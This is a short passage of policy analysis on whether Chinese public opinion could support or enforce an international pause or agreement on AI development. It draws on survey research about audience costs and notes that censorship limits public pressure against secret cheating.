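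Some arguments that would build support for an AI agreement in China could weaken it in the United States. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents approved of restraint more when the government promised future success. Xi could tell the public that a pause would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up, but American senators would hear this too and might oppose the pause because of it.

If Xi publicly committed China to a limit on AI, public opinion might help keep it in place. Li and Chen found that people disapprove when their government abandons a commitment, so Xi could lose some support if he openly withdrew. Public opinion gives Washington little protection against secret cheating, because people in China can't punish a violation they never hear about, and censors could suppress reports of one.
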